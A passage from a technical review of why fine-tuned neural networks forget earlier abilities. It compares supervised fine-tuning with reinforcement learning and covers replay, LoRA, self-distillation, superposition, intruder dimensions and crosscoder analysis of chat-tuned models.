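Liang and colleagues prove that, for a limited period of training, SFT in their model must cause some errors of this kind if the teacher's preference is stronger in one class than the other and the new inputs aren't centred on zero. Reinforcement learning causes none if it starts with no preference among phrasings, because every phrasing earns the same reward. The proof is for a one-layer model with exact, noise-free updates, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how much of the forgetting in language models it explains.

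### On-policy data or negative examples?

Reinforcement learning gets its answers from a different source than SFT, but it also trains on wrong answers, by making them less probable, and often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Lai and colleagues (2025) had also found earlier that reinforcement learning forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues understood their explanation to be the training on wrong answers, while Chen and colleagues understood it to be a particular way of calculating the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than the alternatives. Both groups tested these explanations and rejected them.

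Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Trains only on correct answers | Also uses wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row retained old abilities about equally well, and the two in the bottom row forgot about equally. The comparison between 1–0 Reinforce and SFT is the most direct, because both train only on correct answers. Chen and colleagues removed the advantage calculation and found that the model learned less but forgot about as little, apart from somewhat larger drops on IFEval. Removing the penalty for moving away from the base model also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. (*RL's Razor* had used no such penalty in the first place.)

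It matters that the answers come from the model as it is *currently*, rather than as it was before training. Chen and colleagues had each base model answer the training questions, then used its correct answers for SFT. By the formula above, these answers come from the correct distribution closest to the base model. Yet Llama 3.2 1B, trained on MMLU this way, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on the larger model's answers. Its divergence from the base model was also nearly ten times that under reinforcement learning. Training evidently moved the model far from the distribution that produced the answers, perhaps because it trained twice on a few sampled answers per question, at a high learning rate, and learned their exact wording. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then never reached the same accuracy on the new task.

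In Qwen models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on fresh answers generated at the start of each pass through the data caused little or no forgetting. It also matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task. Developers may therefore be able to get most of the benefit of sampling new answers at every step by sampling them only once per pass.

### Where the prediction is weaker

Across 18 combinations of model, task and method, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. A straight-line fit would therefore account for 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the curve in *RL's Razor*.

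Much of this gap comes from pooling different tasks. Divergences on Countdown were often more than ten times those on the other two tasks, while the drops were similar. When calculated separately for each task from the published figures, the correlations are 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though each is based on only six points. Divergence is therefore not a reliable way to compare forgetting between tasks. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama 3.2 1B had a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while a Qwen model trained on its own MMLU answers had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points.

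Even within a task, the high correlations mostly reflect the large difference between reinforcement learning and SFT. Divergence distinguishes the two methods well, but it is a poor guide for choosing between SFT runs. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of SFT in six settings, and in four of them the kind with the larger divergence forgot less.

Two other papers report similar results. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also compares the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B and science questions, and concludes that divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) finds no association between divergence and scores on old tasks under GRPO, but does find one under evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to the weights and moves towards the versions that earn more reward.

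The rule also can't be general, even in principle, because it uses the model's behaviour on new inputs to predict what happens on old ones. A frozen model with an added module and a perfect switch could diverge widely from the original on every new input and still forget nothing, since it would behave exactly as before on every old one. The rule can hold only when old and new behaviour depend on the same weights in roughly the same way. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why larger shifts on the new task disrupt old knowledge.

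### When reinforcement learning forgets

Reinforcement learning looks less safe over a longer sequence of tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five tasks in sequence: medical pictures, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets, reasoning that skills already met in pretraining may be easy to retain. Backward transfer, the average change in score on the first four tasks from when each was learned to the end of training, works out at −0.28 for SFT, −0.14 for GRPO and −0.18 for GSPO, a related algorithm that also learned more. Average scores on 11 general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 44.9% after SFT, 53.1% after GRPO and 50.9% after GSPO.

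Models trained with reinforcement learning still forgot less than those trained with SFT, but a 14-point loss is serious. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a better result for robot models, which forgot little when they learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning but forgot severely when trained with SFT instead.

The clearest case of reinforcement learning forgetting *more* than SFT is a simulation by Chen and colleagues. They represented old and new behaviour as two bell curves, centred at −3 and 3.5, and the model as a single bell curve that starts near the old one and can't match both. Training that imitates SFT stretches the model's curve towards the new position, while training that imitates reinforcement learning tends to move it there. Once each version had learned the new behaviour, meaning its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, the SFT version had lost 0.64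 of its overlap with the old curve and the reinforcement learning version had lost 0.70.

When Chen and colleagues gave the model a second curve, the result reversed. Reinforcement learning moved the spare curve to the new position and left the old one almost untouched, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. They argue that real language models resemble this second case, because such models already have many distinct kinds of behaviour. But even with two curves, reinforcement learning began to forget when the spare curve started further from its target. This suggests that reinforcement learning protects earlier behaviour least when a concept calls for behaviour unlike anything the model already does.

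None of these comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning uses a language model with more than 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest systems.

### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses this in a model with one old and one new behaviour. SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the probability of the old behaviour to zero. If a fraction λ of the training data is old, the old behaviour keeps probability λ.

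By that result, 1% of old data would preserve only 1% of the old behaviour. But *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* found that a training mixture with as little as 1% pretraining text was enough to stop the model forgetting the pretraining data. The results probably differ because the theory ignores the input. The prompt usually shows whether the old or the new behaviour is wanted, so a language model doesn't have to divide the same probability between them.

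Replay takes little computing time at such low rates, but it requires suitable old data, although the base model can sometimes supply the answers. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) took 5% of the prompts from a model's earlier safety training, had the model answer them again, and added the results to SFT data on school mathematics. This reduced the loss of safe behaviour. Replay can't cover kinds of input that nobody thought to include, so rare behaviour may still be forgotten.

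### Penalties for moving away

When old data aren't available, developers can penalise changes in the model's weights, outputs or activations. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model*, Mukhoti and colleagues (2023) took the last approach with image models, penalising the distance between the base and updated models' features for the same training picture. This considerably reduced forgetting across ten fine-tuning tasks, but the base model has to process each picture too, which adds computation. Activation changes were only weakly linked to forgetting in ParityMNIST, so feature distance may not be a reliable general measure.

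A penalty on outputs has a similar weakness if developers apply it only to new inputs. Luo and colleagues show what it would take to protect an old task. If D is the average divergence per token on text the old model writes for *old* inputs, H is the maximum length in tokens, and B is the range of possible scores, then

$$|\text{change in average score}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H\,D}{2}}$$

For answers of up to 100 tokens and scores between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token means the score can change by at most 0.07. At 0.02 nats per token the limit is 1, which is the full range of the score. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning measures divergence on new inputs, so the bound doesn't apply to it. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, adding that penalty reduced learning on the new task and didn't consistently improve the final scores.

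The paper's own method uses no old data. After each task, it identifies the weights that changed most, assumes the task depends on them, and penalises later changes to them. Backward transfer on the five tasks improved from −0.18 to −0.03, with almost no loss of new-task accuracy. Penalising changes to randomly chosen weights gave hardly any benefit, so the choice of weights seems to matter.

### Changing fewer weights

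LoRA limits the change in another way, by restricting it to a low-rank matrix. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming and mathematics. At common settings, LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning on the new material but kept more of the base model's performance elsewhere. Full fine-tuning made changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than those settings allow, which helps explain both results.

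The protection can be weak when a model has to learn new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of new facts, and its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with their own method, which learned the new facts equally well. Their model has a large table of memory slots and uses a few of them for each input. Training updates only the slots that the model uses much more for the new facts than for ordinary pretraining text. The method requires such a table, which most language models don't have.

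### Learning from a better-informed copy

Reinforcement learning needs a program that can score answers, and many concepts don't have one. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found a way to learn from examples while still training on the model's own answers. They use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question and a worked example of a good answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

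The method works because an example in the prompt can improve a model's answers without changing them more than necessary. On a tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when the prompt included the matching example. The prompted model, which serves as the teacher, diverged from the base model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the same examples by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

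When one model learned chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) it lost each one as training moved to the next. Self-distillation also taught new facts better. After training on natural disasters of 2025, the self-distilled model got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% for SFT. On questions that depended only indirectly on the new facts, the scores were 98% and 80%.

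The method takes about two and a half times as much computation as SFT and about four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. The student sometimes picks up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text" when the student has seen no text. The method also works poorly for large changes in how a model responds, such as teaching it to write out its reasoning when it didn't before. The bell-curve simulation has a similar limit, in that staying close to the base model helps only if the new behaviour is already within reach.

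### When earlier scores rise

Training on something new can also improve a model's performance on old tasks. Most of the improvements in Chen and colleagues' results are under one point and may be noise, but some improvements are much larger. After Luo and colleagues' model learned its five tasks with their protective method, its average on the 11 general benchmarks rose from 59.5% to 64.3%. Its score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, rose from 56.9% to 73.9%, and its score on questions about scanned documents from 65.0% to 75.9%. Luo and colleagues suggest that useful skills from each task build up when later training doesn't erase them.

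These gains are changes in behaviour too. The same model's score on RealworldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

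## Why does learning one feature disturb others?

Shenfeld and colleagues could roughly predict how much a model would forget from how far training had moved it on the new task, but they didn't know why that movement caused forgetting. Research on features partly explains why. A network's features share weights and a limited number of dimensions, so learning a new feature can add noise to the old ones or move them.

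### More features than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 activations can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If it encodes more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks whose features were absent from most inputs.

Rare features can share an activation with little error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an example with two features and a single activation. One feature adds 1 to the activation and the other subtracts 1. The readout for the first keeps only positive values and the readout for the second only negative ones, so both are right whenever just one feature is present. When both features are present, they cancel and neither is detected. If each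 feature appears independently in 5% of inputs, both appear together in only 0.25% of inputs.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) describes this sharing by giving each feature a fraction of a dimension, its allocated capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the vector the layer uses to encode feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. In the lemon example, "yellow" is (1, 0) and "round" is (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, so each has a capacity of 1.

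A third feature, "waxy", halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71), has a dot product of 0.71 with each old feature, which squares to 0.5. Adding it changes the capacities of "yellow" and "round" to 1/(1 + 0 + 0.5), or 0.67 each. "Waxy" has a capacity of 1/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.5. The total is 1.83, and it can never exceed 2, the number of dimensions.

The overlaps are this large only because there are so few dimensions. If 4,096 perpendicular features of length 1 filled all 4,096 dimensions of a layer, a new feature of length 1 could have a dot product of only 1/64 with each of them. Each old feature would then keep a capacity of 0.9998, though the new one would still have only 0.5.

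### When overlap changes an output

Suppose the lemon that is 0.9 yellow and 0.6 round is also waxy, and the updated model encodes the waxiness at full strength. The activations become (1.61, 1.31). The old readout for yellowness takes the first number, so it gives 1.61 instead of 0.9. The new feature adds 0.71 of its strength to that readout. This can happen on old inputs too, because many lemons the base model handled were waxy, even though it had no feature for waxiness.

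On a lemon without wax, the activations are still (0.9, 0.6) and every old readout gives the same value as before, even though the capacity of "yellow" has fallen by a third. Capacity depends only on the feature vectors, not on how often features appear together. Similarly, a new word's embedding can overlap with old features without affecting prompts that don't contain the word.

Even when the new feature is present, a non-linear readout can sometimes remove the leak. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each leaks into the other two at −0.5 times its strength. A readout that replaces negative values with zero removes this leak if only one feature is present. If all three are present equally, they add up to zero, and no readout can distinguish that from an input with none of them.

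Training can also change old outputs by moving the old feature vectors or their readouts. If "yellow" shrinks from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0), the old readout gives 0.72 for the lemon, whether or not it is waxed. But if training doesn't change the old vectors or readouts, and the new feature is absent from the earlier inputs, the outputs for those inputs stay the same, however much the directions overlap.

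### How training moves a feature

Masip and colleagues analyse this movement in a small network they call the feature-reader model. Its input is a list of feature strengths, so the features are known. The network multiplies each strength $f_i$ by its feature vector $\phi_i$, adds up the results, and takes the dot product of the sum with a readout vector $w$, called a probe. Each task has its own probe, but all tasks share the feature vectors. When a new task begins, gradient descent trains the feature vectors and the new probe, while the old probes stay fixed.

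A feature vector can rotate or change length. If it rotates towards another feature, both lose capacity. If it gets shorter, which Masip and colleagues call fading, it loses capacity to any features it overlaps with. Either change can also cause readout misalignment, in which a probe fitted before the change no longer gives the right value for the feature. If the feature has kept its full capacity, a new probe can correct this.

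The average change to a feature vector in one training step on the new task is

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Bigl(\sum_j \gamma_j\,s_{ij}-\beta_i\Bigr)w$$

where η is the step size, $\gamma_j = w\cdot\phi_j$ is how strongly the new probe reads feature j, $s_{ij}$ is the average of $f_if_j$ on the new inputs, and $\beta_i$ is the average of the target times $f_i$. The bracket is simply the average of the network's error multiplied by the strength of feature i. The vector therefore moves if the network's errors tend to occur when the feature is present, and it moves along the direction of the new probe.

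Suppose the new inputs contain only "yellow", at strength 1, and the new probe is (0.5, 0.5). The output is then 0.5. In the old task, yellowness counted towards a positive answer, and the old probe is (1, 0). Here is the result of one training step of size 0.2:

| Role of "yellow" in the new task | Target | Error | New vector for "yellow" | Old probe now reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1 | −0.5 | (1.05, 0.05) | 1.05 |
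| Irrelevant | 0 | 0.5 | (0.95, −0.05) | 0.95 |
| Opposite | −1 | 1.5 | (0.85, −0.15) | 0.85 |

When the role is reversed, the vector moves three times as far as in the other two cases. It rotates, fades from a length of 1 to 0.86, and drops in capacity to 0.96 because it now overlaps with "round". This is why Masip and colleagues identify shared features with conflicting roles as the worst case. The vector moves even further if the feature regularly appears alongside others that the new probe reads strongly, because their errors also contribute to the movement.

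"Round" never appears in the new inputs, so its strength is zero, the bracket is zero, and its vector stays at (0, 1). In the best case, then, two tasks share no features, and training on one does not change the features of the other.

Weight decay, which is part of many training methods, removes some of this protection. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the current data use that weight. If the shrinkage is 0.001% per step, an unused feature loses about 10% of its length in 10,000 steps.

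Adding more probes increases the risk of disturbing features that appear in the new inputs but are irrelevant to the new task. Such a feature doesn't interfere with the new task if it is perpendicular to every new probe, because it then has no effect on their outputs. In a 20-dimensional layer, one probe leaves 19 perpendicular dimensions, but five probes can leave as few as 15. Training pushes the irrelevant features into this smaller space, where they overlap more.

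Adding a second layer can also make old features less stable. In the one-layer model, each feature has its own weights, but with a second layer, all features pass through the same weights, so training on new features can move old ones that never appear during that training. Masip and colleagues expect fading to be more common than rotation in deep networks, because a change at any layer can shorten a feature, while keeping its direction requires all layers to stay coordinated.

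Real networks often use the same output layer for old and new tasks. An image classifier that learns to recognise horses also learns not to output "dog" for pictures of horses, so training weakens any feature that appears in those pictures and contributes to "dog". With the usual softmax output, this pressure is proportional to the probability the model assigns to "dog" for a picture of a horse, so it is strong at 0.3 and negligible at 0.001. Language models are closer to this situation than to one with separate probes, because all their words share a single output layer.

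### Experiments with known features

To test the analysis, Masip and colleagues trained networks on five tasks in turn, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and five probes per task. Each feature was absent from 90% of the examples. In one setting, only a task's own features appeared during that task. In the other, any feature could appear, but the targets still depended only on the task's own features.

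In the one-layer network, there was little forgetting when tasks used separate features. There was much more when tasks shared features, as old features overlapped, weakened and became harder for their probes to read. Adding probes or layers made this worse. In deeper networks, performance fell even on tasks with separate features. Those features kept most of their capacity, but their vectors grew longer, so the old probes no longer read them correctly.

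In the shared setting, most of a task's features are irrelevant to the next task, but their roles don't conflict. Further experiments varied the roles in tasks that shared all their features. The old tasks lost 21% of their original performance when the features kept their roles, 33% when the roles were reversed, and 36% when the features became irrelevant. Reversed roles cause the largest movement in the formula, but irrelevance did slightly more damage over a full training run. Masip and colleagues suggest that training does nothing to maintain a feature that doesn't help with the current task, whereas a feature with a reversed role is still useful. The gap between 33% and 36% is too small to say with confidence which case is worse.

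Much of the lost performance was recoverable. When features kept their roles, a newly fitted probe recovered almost all of the 21% loss. The new task had reinforced the features and made them longer, but the old probe was calibrated for shorter ones. Centred kernel alignment stayed high in this case, so a tester relying on it would have seen little sign of the problem.

When the roles were reversed, a new probe still showed a loss of 16%, even though the features had become about 44% longer and had gained capacity. The loss comes from how the old task used overlaps between features. Suppose its probe gives one feature a positive weight and another a negative weight, which works well if the two feature vectors point in opposite directions. If the new task turns them towards each other, the probe can no longer separate them, however strongly the layer encodes both. High capacity therefore doesn't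 guarantee that a probe can still read an old combination of features.

### A small image model

In an ordinary network, nobody knows the features in advance. Masip and colleagues trained a six-layer Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. It learned five tasks in turn, each with its own pair of classes and its own output layer: dogs and trucks, cats and cars, horses and birds, frogs and deer, and aeroplanes and ships. The researchers then trained a crosscoder on the successive models to estimate the features the models had in common, and followed the five most important features for each task.

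Accuracy on each pair fell as the model learned the next ones. The overlap between features stayed fairly stable, but the important features generally grew longer while the model was learning their task and shorter afterwards. The training didn't use weight decay, so that can't explain the shortening. Many of the important features for telling dogs from trucks seemed to respond to backgrounds such as grass and asphalt. These backgrounds also appear in pictures of horses or ships, so the features remained present in later tasks but had different roles.

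The researchers then checked whether misaligned readouts had caused the loss of accuracy. For each old task, they built a new output layer from the current feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. If misalignment were the only problem, the new layer should have restored the accuracy. It did so for dogs and trucks, whose features are similar to those for cats and cars, but made little difference to the other tasks. Masip and colleagues conclude that fading was the main cause.

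The evidence for this is indirect. If all of a task's features faded equally and nothing else in the layer changed, the scores for its two classes would shrink together and the higher one would normally stay higher. Fading changes answers when the old features become weak relative to other signals. The rebuilt output layer could also have failed because the crosscoder had missed or mixed up some features. Fitting a new probe on labelled pictures, as in the synthetic experiments, would have been a more direct test.

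The pattern also varied with the layer and the set-up. Two earlier layers gained capacity as training went on, although previous studies found that early layers change little. When all ten classes shared one output layer, the features faded less and overlapped more.

Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary. They studied one small network on one dataset, and they haven't tested how much their conclusions depend on the crosscoder they trained, which may find different features when trained from a different random start. The working assumption that each feature is a single direction also has exceptions, such as the days of the week, which language models represent in more than one dimension.

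### Weak features fade first

In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) ask whether a network is more likely to forget features that overlap more. They invented 50 features and used a fixed random network to turn each combination of them into a signal of 2,000 numbers. A fixed rule assigned each combination to one of 25 classes. The network under study had to compress the signal into nine numbers, or five in another version, and then predict the class. They trained it on a series of tasks, each with its own features, and replayed some examples from earlier tasks.

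The researchers had invented the features, so they could present one at a time and record the resulting activations as its feature vector. They measured a feature's strength, R, by the length of this vector. Its overlap with other features, S, was the sum of the squares of how far their vectors extend along its direction. They defined forgetting as a fall in strength and fitted an equation that predicted the change in strength from R, S and the time since the feature first appeared in training.

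Features overlapped more when each input contained fewer of them. Overlap also grew during training, apart from a temporary dip at the start of each task. The largest losses of strength occurred in features that were both weak and heavily overlapped, especially soon after they first appeared in training. Strong features lost little strength even when they overlapped heavily.

This fits the formula for allocated capacity, which in terms of these two quantities is

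$$C_i = \frac{R_i^2}{R_i^2+S_i}$$

With an overlap of 1, a feature of strength 2 has a capacity of 0.8, and one of strength 0.5 has a capacity of 0.2. The features Wasilewski and colleagues found most vulnerable therefore have the least capacity. A newly learned concept may start out with little capacity, and so may old features that were rarely useful in the original training.

The tasks in this study used separate features, which would have completely protected the old ones in the one-layer feature-reader model. The old features still lost strength, probably because the network receives all the features mixed together in the 2,000 numbers and processes them through several layers of shared weights. The replayed examples also affect the old features directly. Ordinary networks also have shared weights, so using different concepts in the new training data doesn't by itself protect the old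 ones.

Wasilewski and colleagues didn't test whether the features that faded caused any wrong answers, and a shorter feature vector may still be long enough for the classifier. Their fitted equation also varied between runs, although the direction of the main effects stayed the same.

### New directions in the weights

Researchers can also look for interference in the weights, without identifying any features. Singular value decomposition rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of components. Each component measures how far the input extends along one direction, multiplies that amount by a number called the singular value, and adds the result to the output along another direction. The components with the largest singular values have the most influence on the output.

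Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these components before and after training. In models trained with LoRA, some of the strongest components, which they call intruder dimensions, pointed in directions unlike those of any component of the original matrix. The original directions already span the whole space, but in 4,096 dimensions a new direction can still have a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with every one of them.

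Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruder dimensions among the ten strongest components of each matrix, and instead slightly adjusted the existing components. LoRA produced many intruder dimensions, both in RoBERTa, a small language model trained on classification tasks, and in Llama 2 7B, trained on mathematics or code. They largely disappeared when LoRA used a very high rank.

Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more. Across training runs of RoBERTa with different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97. For Llama 2 it was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task, so it seemed possible to weaken them without losing what the model had learned from that task.

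Shuttleworth and colleagues tried this by finding the strongest intruder in each matrix and multiplying its singular value by a number below 1. The table shows some of the results as percentage changes. "Forgetting" is the rise in pretraining loss that fine-tuning caused.

| Model, new task and LoRA rank | Accuracy at 0.7 | Forgetting at 0.7 | Accuracy at 0.3 | Forgetting at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
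| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| RoBERTa, entailment, 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics, 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics, 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, code, 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |

At 0.7, forgetting falls with little or no loss of accuracy. At 0.3, the loss depends heavily on the model, and in the rank-16 mathematics model the intruders were evidently contributing to performance on the new task. In RoBERTa, weakening an original component of similar strength instead of an intruder increased forgetting.

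The mechanism may be the same kind of leak as in the waxy lemon example. Suppose an intruder has a singular value of 32, and an old activation of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 1/64 with its input direction. The intruder then adds 0.5 to the output, even though the old activation is almost perpendicular to that direction. This explanation is only a plausible reading of Shuttleworth and colleagues' results, because they studied directions in the weights and didn't identify the features those directions affected.

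Weakening an intruder also makes the whole update smaller, which might reduce forgetting by itself. Xie and Alanwar (2026) controlled for this in *The Intruder Threshold* by comparing changes of equal size. A weak update in a new direction only tilts the existing components slightly, but above a certain strength it becomes a component of its own, an intruder. They calculated this threshold for each layer from the singular values of the original matrix. In this comparison, layers predicted to be above the threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it.

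The predicted thresholds were within a factor of two of the measured ones in 82% of cases, across 18 LoRA-trained models. Using each model's median measured threshold for all its layers would have done about as well, at 83%. The formula is more useful for telling layers apart, which a single number can't do, and it needs no measurements of the trained model.

Xie and Alanwar also multiplied whole updates by different amounts and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on mathematics, the typical layer's threshold for developing an intruder was 1.74 times the update's trained strength. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 6.3 at half the trained strength, 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at double and 15,562 at four times. Across 16 models, those with lower thresholds began to deteriorate earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.86.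 Limiting each layer's update according to its threshold reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, with no loss on the new task.

*VeFA* (2025) reports that a layer can have a moderate number of intruders that together account for a large part of the update, or many that account for little of it. The number of intruders is therefore an incomplete measure of the risk.

Intruder dimensions also can't explain forgetting in general. Full fine-tuning produces almost none, yet in Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments it usually caused more forgetting than LoRA after a single task, even when both reached the same accuracy. Xie and Alanwar find that full fine-tuning spreads its update over many directions, each far too weak to cross the threshold. The forgetting probably comes from many small changes to directions the model already uses, which is closer to what happens to the feature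 vectors in Masip and colleagues' model.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. This time, the LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the lowest-rank LoRA models, which had the most of them, lost their earlier skills fastest.

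## Does fine-tuning create new features or redirect old ones?

Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder to find the features shared by successive versions of a small image model. Researchers have applied the same tool to language models before and after fine-tuning, to see whether fine-tuning creates new features or changes how the model uses old ones. If fine-tuning mostly redirects old features, some behaviour that seems lost may be recoverable.

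### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each vector represents a single feature. A crosscoder extends this to two models given the same text. Each item in its shared dictionary has two vectors, one for the base model and one for the updated model. An encoder takes in both models' activations and gives each item a single strength. Two decoders, one per model, then use these same strengths to rebuild each model's activations from its own vectors.

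If an item helps to rebuild only one model's activations, training should shrink its vector for the other model to zero. Researchers therefore sort the items by the lengths, or norms, of their two vectors:

$$\Delta = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d^{\text{updated}}\|-\|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d^{\text{updated}}\|,\|d^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

A small dictionary for fruit might look like this:

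| Item | Base vector | Updated vector | Δ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | Shared |
| Round | (0, 1) | (0, 0.9) | 0.45 | Shared |
| Waxy | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | Updated-only |
| Striped | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 0 | Base-only |

A fully waxy lemon that is 0.9 yellow and 0.6 round has strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 1 and 0. The base decoder turns these into (0.9, 0.6) and the updated decoder into (1.61, 1.25). On this reading, fine-tuning has created a feature for waxiness and removed one for stripes.

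### When an old concept looks new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this reading can be badly wrong. A crosscoder has to be trained to use only a few items at a time. The original version does this with an L1 penalty, which adds to the training error each item's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two vectors. This penalty can make an old concept look new in two ways.

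Complete shrinkage can make an existing concept look new. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the updated model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, and the crosscoder's penalty is 0.7 times the contribution it assigns. If it assigns a contribution of c, the loss for the base model is (0.3 − c)² + 0.7c, which is lowest at c = 0. The loss for the updated model is (1 − c)² + 0.7c, which is lowest at c = 0.65. The base vector therefore shrinks to zero and Δ is 1, although the base model already encoded the concept at 30% of its later strength.

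The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses different items for the same concept in the two models. If both models encode a concept with a vector of length 1, a single shared item adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A base-only item and an updated-only item with the same vector also add 2 in total, so training doesn't favour the shared item. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

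To detect both problems, they take the updated vector of an apparently new item and calculate what multiple of it best helps explain the base model's activations. Dividing this by the same quantity for the updated model gives a ratio near 0 for a new concept and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3. They calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt, where a high value indicates decoupling, and for the part it missed, where a high value indicates shrinkage. An item passes if the first ratio is below 0.5 and the second is below 0.2. The first threshold is fairly lenient, because an item can pass even if other items represent the same concept in the base model at nearly half strength.

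Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with the version Google trained as a chat assistant, using activations from a middle layer. The L1 crosscoder classified 3,176 items as belonging only to the chat model, and most of them failed the check. Minder and colleagues then trained another crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that has no penalty on length. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest items in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. A shared item takes up one of these places instead of the two needed for a pair of duplicates, so training favours the shared item. This crosscoder had fewer chat-only items, but most of them passed. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

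Many of the surviving items have a clear meaning. One responds when a user states something false, and others respond to different kinds of requests the model should refuse. Another responds more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?"

### Do the new items explain the new behaviour?

An item with a clear meaning may still have little effect on the output. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations on a conversation, added the chat vectors of selected items, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. A larger drop in KL divergence means that the added items account for more of the difference between the models.

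They ranked 3,176 items from the BatchTopK crosscoder by Δ and tested each half. Over the second to tenth tokens of an answer, the half with the higher Δ reduced the divergence by 50%, and the other half reduced it by only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, items with a higher Δ reduced the divergence no more than those with a lower Δ, although the ratio check identified the items that mattered.

Even the whole dictionary leaves much of the difference unexplained. Swapping everything either crosscoder had captured reduced the divergence by 78% early in the answer and by 59% over full answers. Over full answers, swapping the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild reduced the divergence slightly more than swapping the part it had rebuilt.

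Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Suppose the base model has a direction for "joke", and after fine-tuning the same direction also responds to insults. On insults, only the updated model's activations contain that direction, so the crosscoder may add an updated-only item for it even though the base model already had the direction.

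### Reserving space for differences

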